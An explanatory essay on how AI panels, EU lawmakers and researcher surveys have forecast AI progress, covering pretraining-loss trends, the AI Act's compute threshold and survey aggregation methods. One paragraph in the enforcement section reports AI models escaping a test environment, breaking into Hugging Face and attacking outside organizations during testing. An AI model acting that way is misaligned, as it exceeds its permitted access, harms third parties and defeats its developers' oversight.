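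The change on general AI is harder to interpret. A panel that can't agree on a definition can't give a date, so its members' views may have changed a lot without the report showing it. Some members might think current systems already meet an easy definition, while others think systems that meet a strict one are decades away. In 2016 hardly anyone could have claimed that AGI already existed under any definition. The disagreement is therefore a sign of progress, but readers can't infer from it when a system will meet the stricter definitions.

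Some of the movement may also come from changes in membership. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, was the only person on both the 2016 and 2021 panels, and Walsh served in both 2021 and 2026. The first panel had economists and roboticists; the second added several scholars of law and ethics, which probably helps explain its attention to discrimination. Because the panels shared almost no members, each report records what a different group of respected experts would sign at the time, and comparing the reports doesn't show how far any individual changed their mind.

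The panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." It also wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be, and that if the pace held, the next five years should surprise us just as much. This is an odd position for a forecaster, because anyone who expects progress to exceed their forecast should already have raised the forecast. The panel could reply that it didn't say whether progress would be faster or slower than expected, or that it expected surprises about which abilities would appear, not about overall speed. The second reply is better, since that is roughly what happened to the 2021 panel.

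### Was scaling running out?

The panel made one claim that comes close to a forecast. It wrote that scaling was "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier was shifting toward reasoning, in which a finished model uses more computing power on each problem. As Constantin summarizes it, new high-quality data was getting scarce and computing power too expensive. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

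On November 22, twelve days after the report appeared, OpenAI released data that allow a test. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. A model's loss on each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that piece. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 0.51 if it was 60%. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of equally likely options, here 2 and 1.67. Lower loss or perplexity means better prediction.

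In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these measurements for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Two days later, METR published an analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the results, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

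The scaling laws would suggest the opposite. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss above some floor. Each increase therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the line should flatten unless resources grow or methods improve faster and faster.

The panel's description fits 2023 to 2025 well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart. The progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens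 whatever led to good answers. At the end of 2025, it was reasonable to conclude that pretraining had stalled.

By the time the panel published, that conclusion no longer held for OpenAI. Raschka (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*) takes the data as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still yields gains. Anthropic's chief science officer showed on December 4 that the company's curve also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

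Loss can still fall when data is scarce, because developers can learn to get more out of the data they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this on a small scale. They trained models on every combination of yearly public datasets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer designs only 3.7 times. The newer datasets drew partly on more of the web, but they also reflected better extraction and filtering. The result suggests that a shortage of new text need not stop progress. It may not carry over to the largest models, though, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

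There are also reasons to distrust the figure of seven. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, starting with GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but because longer pieces are harder to predict, it could have made the earlier decline look too slow and so exaggerated the contrast.

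According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. This would make the break less alarming, because the steep line would reflect a period of catching up. At METR's fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. That averages roughly 0.05 a year over the four years, twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the future than the latest slope.

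Broader measures give some support to caution. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices that combine many capability tests show no matching break, and METR hypothesized on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Results from a few more OpenAI models and comparable figures from other companies would do more to settle the question than further analysis of the same 13 points.

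The panel was probably right that new high-quality text is getting scarce, and it accurately described the two or three years before its report. A reader who concluded from the report that the gains from pretraining were ending would have been wrong about OpenAI for most of 2026. The panel could hardly have known this, because OpenAI kept the figures private until after the report came out.

### The International AI Safety Report

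Five years is a long time between reports on a subject that changes this quickly. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 asked for a more frequent one, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of neural networks. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, so it can discuss progress without first settling what would count as AGI.

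The interim report by Bengio and others, published in May 2024, said that experts disagreed about whether progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, even in the near future. According to the report, they disagreed mainly about whether more computing power and refinements of existing methods would be enough to make models reliable, or whether this would need new breakthroughs. The report's numerical forecasts were conditional. If trends continued, it said, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together these amount to an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. The width of this range suggests how uncertain forecasts were two and a half years ahead, even for inputs.

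The chapters of the first full edition, published in January 2025, covered evidence only up to December 5, 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard problems in programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to redo the chapters, so Bengio, the chair, added a note at the front. He warned that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and that letting models compute for longer might overcome limits described in the main text. The chapters therefore gave an older and more cautious picture than his note did.

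In October 2025 the team published a short update on capabilities and their implications for risk, because so much had happened since January. Reasoning models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out the models helping novices make biological weapons. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

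The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared on February 3, 2026, and had more than 100 contributors. They found the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, science and autonomous work, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and noted that improvements increasingly came from training after pretraining. They also described failures at simple tasks such as counting objects. In AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio spoke of "significant leaps in model capabilities" in a single year.

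The remark about later training stages became outdated even faster than the AI100 panel's claim about scaling. The International AI Safety Report had summarized the available evidence correctly, but METR's fitted lines bend in February 2026, the month the report came out.

The International AI Safety Report again said that progress to 2030 might slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research. It projected that, at the recent rate, AI would by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. This already looks cautious. METR's 80% time horizon for the Mythos preview was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Two eight-hour days are about five times as long, or 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon would reach two days in about 17 months, in late 2027.

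### Membership, consensus and delay

For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The nominees can be scientists. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

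The safety report also makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This removes one motive for adjusting a forecast, because there is no proposal that a particular date would help justify.

But an independent panel still has to write a single text that its members can agree on. Suppose five members put the chance of general AI within 15 years at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Their average is about 21%, which is high enough to justify substantial preparation, but they are more likely to agree on a sentence like "the timing is highly uncertain". AI100's first two panels never published members' probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score for them or tell whether the average rose between 2016 and 2021. The International AI Safety Report handles this better by describing the competing views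 and what divides them, but it doesn't report how many of its experts hold each view. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts are split almost evenly or only a few dissent.

Delay matters more as progress speeds up. On a random day, the latest AI100 report is on average 2.5 years old, not counting the months of drafting. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 20-fold in that time. The annual International AI Safety Report is on average six months old. With an evidence cutoff eight weeks before publication, as in the 2025 edition, its evidence is about eight months old, and task length has slightly more than doubled since the cutoff. The interim updates shorten the delay further, but each covers a single topic and has fewer authors, so it gets less of the scrutiny that makes the main report dependable.

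Panels are late and vague about dates, but they seem to make fewer outright mistakes about the present. Littman's panel accurately described what GPT-3 could do, and Bengio's team warned within weeks that o3 had changed the situation. Many reviewers from different fields can catch a misread graph or an exaggerated claim, and a chair who depends on all of them is unlikely to predict AGI for next year based on a company's blog post. The same caution makes panels slow to say that a limit has disappeared. The 2021 panel called the limits of language models fundamental, as most of the field then believed, and an official who wanted the minority view had to look elsewhere.

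## The European Union's AI Act and general-purpose models

Lawmakers have to decide what kind of AI their rules cover, and the European Union did so in public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament then rewrote it and reached a deal in December 2023. None of the drafts predicts when general AI will arrive, but each shows what its drafters thought AI was at the time.

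### Sorting systems by purpose

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use that a provider names in its instructions and advertising. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed some other systems as high-risk, including those used as safety components in certain regulated products and those with specific uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems would have to test and document them, use suitable training data and allow for human oversight. Providers of chatbots would only have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. Most other systems would carry no new duties.

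A program that ranks job applicants fit this scheme easily. GPT-3, then eleven months old, did not, because OpenAI sold customers access to it for many different uses. If a small firm built a hiring tool on GPT-3, the firm would count as the provider of a high-risk system and would have to vouch for training data that only OpenAI had. OpenAI would probably have no obligations, because it had never offered GPT-3 specifically for hiring. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to regulate such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas, and it could not add a model.

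The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) called AI an "emerging general-purpose technology". It used the term as economists do, for a technology that many industries can use, like electricity, not for a single model that can do many tasks. It also noted that most AI systems still followed rules written by programmers. The main policy options it compared ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI applications. They differed in how many applications they covered and how strictly, and none focused on the underlying model.

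The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, defined narrow AI in *A definition of AI* (2018) as systems that perform one or a few specific tasks, and general AI as a system able to perform most human activities. The group classed every deployed system as narrow and said general AI would still need common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and the ability to set its own purpose, among other things. It gave no date. The Mission Villani, which advised the French government in 2018, thought a machine that could match people in all fields was "still very far" away. Both judgments were reasonable at the time. But GPT-3 did more than a few tasks and far less than most human activities, so it fit neither of the expert group's definitions.

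In a speech in May 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, between 2018 and 2020, "we" had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. This revision of about 24 years rested on weak evidence. When asked for its sources, the Commission pointed to remarks by the heads of AI companies, and scientists called on von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. The forecast is too vague to score, because "approach human reasoning" fits the mathematical proofs of 2026 but not the failures at simple tasks that the International AI Safety Report described that year.

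### From exemption to obligation

The first draft of the AI Act to address general-purpose systems by name exempted them. The presidency of the Council of the European Union (2021) wrote it for a meeting on November 30, 2021, exactly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft listed question answering and translation as examples of what such systems do. Under a new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated use, such as a small firm using it in a hiring tool, would have to meet the Act's requirements.

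The Council reversed this position within a year. In May 2022 France, which then held the presidency, proposed applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. Ministers adopted a version of this on December 6, 2022. It left the details to a later Commission act and exempted providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. The vote came six days after ChatGPT's release, but national ambassadors had approved the text earlier in November, before the release, so ChatGPT could not have prompted the Council's decision to cover such systems.

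Recent advances in AI probably explain how much further Parliament went than the Commission and the Council. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, twelve members of Parliament working on the bill published an open letter saying that powerful AI was developing faster than expected and asking for a world summit on controlling it. In June, Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models". Stanford researchers had coined the term in 2021, and Biden's executive order also used it in October 2023. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply regardless of how customers used the model, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed.

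In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy objected to the proposed rules for general-purpose models. They wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that if Europe wanted to compete at the top, it needed to "regulate the applications and not the technology". The argument also served French and German industrial interests, since each country had a startup building large models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament refused to drop the rules, and the compromise in December put lighter duties on most models and heavier ones on the most capable.

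The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act's preamble lists loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons among these risks. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance but doubted that the rules would stay suited to the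 technology.

### The compute threshold

Lawmakers wanted the heavier duties to fall on models with "high-impact capabilities", which they defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure before release, so the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order of October 2023.

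A developer can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

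| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 |

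In December 2023 the Commission said that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was sensible then, but within 13 months a model below it was close to the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computing power, and V3 did better than GPT-4 on most tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by giving V3 a comparatively small amount of further training in reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

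Two changes in method weakened the link between the threshold and capability. Reasoning models improve partly by computing for longer when they answer a question, but the Act's threshold counts only the computation used in training. Training also became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, only slightly more than GPT-3 used.

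The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The legal standard of high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays fixed, so a company whose model has fallen behind has a reasonable case for an exemption.

Lawmakers anticipated some of the problems with the training-compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, based on the model's test results, number of users and other criteria. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The threshold has worked well for finding the companies that officials should question first, because the largest developers train models far above it. But it was already out of date as a measure of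 what a model can do when the duties attached to it took effect in August 2025.

In an open letter, several nonprofits, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power.

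### The code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the working groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code that summer, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

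The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In 2019 the Commission's expert group had treated dangers from much more advanced AI as a longer-term concern that deserved regular review. By 2025 some of the largest AI companies had agreed to test for one of those dangers, loss of control.

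The safety chapter also covers AI timelines. A developer that ranks its models by tiers of risk must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and has to explain its assumptions. This is a better forecasting exercise than anything the Commission did for itself before 2021, because it ties a date to a defined level of ability. The companies know the most about their own models, but they have a reason to name late dates. Outsiders can check the estimates only if someone publishes them.

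Parts of the code remain hard to interpret. In October 2026 DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the code's ten commitments. It explains how a company should divide the work of overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and of checking that the controls work. Following the code also gives companies less legal protection than following a formal technical standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

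### Enforcement for models, delay for uses

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the office gained these powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

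The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, are still not in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on July 8, moved the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In it, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Only eight member states had given the Commission a contact point for supervision by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the delay only gives the EU more time. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

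The Act's first serious challenge involves models that companies were still testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, according to Bloomberg's sources, though a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

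The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk. The gap exists because the Act grew out of product safety law, where duties normally begin when a company puts something on the market. That suits household appliances, but an AI model can break into another company's computers before it goes on sale.

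### Whether sorting by use was a mistake

The Commission could have seen the problem with its 2021 proposal without a forecast, because GPT-3 was already on sale and OpenAI had described its range of abilities in a public paper. The Council's exemption that November is harder to excuse, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had asked for rules on general-purpose systems in August. The twelve members' letter of April 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, is the best evidence that the people writing the law were surprised.

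The Commission also had a good reason to start by regulating uses. In January 2021, three months before the proposal, the Dutch government resigned because tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using software that flagged applicants as high-risk. Regulators did not need to predict general AI to see that such systems could ruin people's lives. A requirement for hiring tools also applies whether they use hand-written rules or a language model, so much of the proposal survived the change in technology.

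The 2026 amendment applied a use-based rule to general-purpose systems by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as those where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A provider cannot avoid the ban by leaving the use out of its instructions, as the Council's 2022 text would have allowed.

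Rules based on how AI is used still require some forecasting. The Commission made the provider's intended purpose the test, which assumed that most important systems would have one. In effect, it predicted that AI would stay specialized, which was already doubtful in 2021. The proposal only gave officials the power to add uses, so the Council and Parliament had to add new chapters to correct this assumption.

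The mistake probably caused little delay. A chapter on general-purpose models in the 2021 proposal would have gone through the same negotiations, and the chapter that lawmakers added late took effect more than two years before the earliest date now set for the high-risk rules. But the mistake did lower the chapter's quality, because negotiators settled the main terms in a few weeks at the end of 2023, under pressure from three governments, and left most of the detail for later. The EU also benefited from being slow, since the law would have exempted GPT-4 if the EU had quickly passed the text of November 2021.

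## Surveys of AI researchers: the date of human-level AI

The longest series of AI researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Some of the steps that turn researchers' answers into a published year change that year by more than any recent advance in AI has.

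### From a questionnaire to a date

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. For the 2022 survey, it randomly selected half of the people who had published the previous year at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It contacted about 4,271 of them, and 738 (17%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023, the team added four more venues, found 18,459 working addresses, and received 2,778 replies (15%).

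Low response rates can bias a survey's results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. The invitations therefore described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong views on the future of AI had no special reason to accept. The team also tried offering payment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 people, one of which was offered $50. More people replied in the group offered payment, so the team then made the offer to everyone.

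These precautions seem to have kept enthusiasts from dominating, since only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. But this is also a weakness, because most respondents were forecasting something they hadn't thought about at length. Their expertise is in building AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting.

Everyone asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sees the same definition, which covers every task, and is told to assume that science continues without major disruption. A random half then say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

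The two halves gave different answers on average, although they should have agreed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years among people who named years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern after processing the answers, with the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody has shown which half came closer to what researchers believe, or whether most of them had a settled belief before the survey.

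To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability of HLMI by every future year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb toward 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another its time scale. For example, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a time scale of 16.9 years closely matches these answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

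Grace and colleagues then average the respondents' probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year when that average reaches 50%, so it may be a year that no respondent named.

### The dates

The table also includes the surveys' question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations instead of tasks. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Year asked | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
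|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 20% | — | 2060 | — |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each question went to a random subset of respondents. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, or 36.6 years away, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060.

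The 10% dates have attracted much less attention than the 50% dates, though in 2023 the 10% date was only four years away. Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027, even though the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. This is partly because seven of the nine years before the original 10% date had passed without HLMI, and forecasters have to move the probability they gave those years to later ones. The 10% date still got closer, from nine years away to seven and then four.

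In the 2019 survey, published in 2022, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do every or almost every task people can do now, an easier standard than AI Impacts' "every task". AI Impacts warns that differences like this make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own. The near-identical dates of 2061, 2060 and 2060 are therefore weaker evidence of stable opinion than they seem.

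Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant, and in a group this small it could easily be due to chance. Unlike the rows of the table, though, this comparison follows the same individuals, and it shows no sign that researchers were moving toward earlier dates before GPT-3.

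### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the dates by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of arriving were 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and FAOL was defined only by whether the machines could be built. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that isn't the definition respondents read. Slow adoption can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction.

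The order of the questions is a more likely cause. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. So they had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations, whereas the HLMI group may have thought only of ordinary work when they read "every task". Also, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, which should make its date somewhat earlier, but not by decades. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

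Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held much the same views.

Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate without asking for a date. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone joined five years ago and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance since then, the rest would take 20 years at the same speed. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI date some support, but reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is much easier than doing every task, and the calculation leaves out any acceleration.

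Dates make the disagreement look larger than it is, because the curves are nearly flat after the first few decades. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047 and the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051. Researchers therefore gave human-level AI about a half or about a fifth chance of arriving by around the middle of the century, depending on the question's wording.

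The 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys can also be expressed as a change in probability. A straight line through the 2022 survey's 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060 gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 survey gave 50% by that year, a rise of 17 percentage points, though the true rise is probably smaller because the real curve climbs faster in its early years. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" therefore made nearly twice as much difference as the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The wording alone makes the 2047 date uncertain by several decades, apart from any doubt about whether researchers can forecast AI at all.

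### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depended on how Grace and colleagues had processed them. His analysis, which AI Impacts published, changes the curves, the averaging, the separation of HLMI from FAOL, and how the chart shows disagreement.

The choice of curve affected the result least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, so an error of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. Some of the fits were very poor as a result. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that go through all three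 points. The combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of averaging matters much more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues took the mean. He also pooled the answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) with equal weight.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
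|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 shows how extreme answers affect a mean. Grace and colleagues count "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents think that machines will never do every job, the average probability can't rise above 80% in any year of practical interest, however confident the others are. A median depends on how many doubters there are, but not on how extreme their answers are.

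The median ignores extreme answers, which loses information at the early end of the curve. Among people who gave probabilities for FAOL within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12%. The difference comes from a minority who think it fairly likely. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide for someone deciding whether to prepare, because the median leaves out most of the minority's warning. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he chose it mainly for mathematical convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

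He considered another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method fails on these data, though, because many respondents' curves give a chance of practically 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can push the combined figure to 0% or 100%.

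It is doubtful that any single average makes sense for FAOL. Adamczewski found that the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a mean close to 50% matches almost nobody's answer. The median is also unreliable, because when the clusters are about the same size, a few people switching from one to the other can move it most of the way between them.

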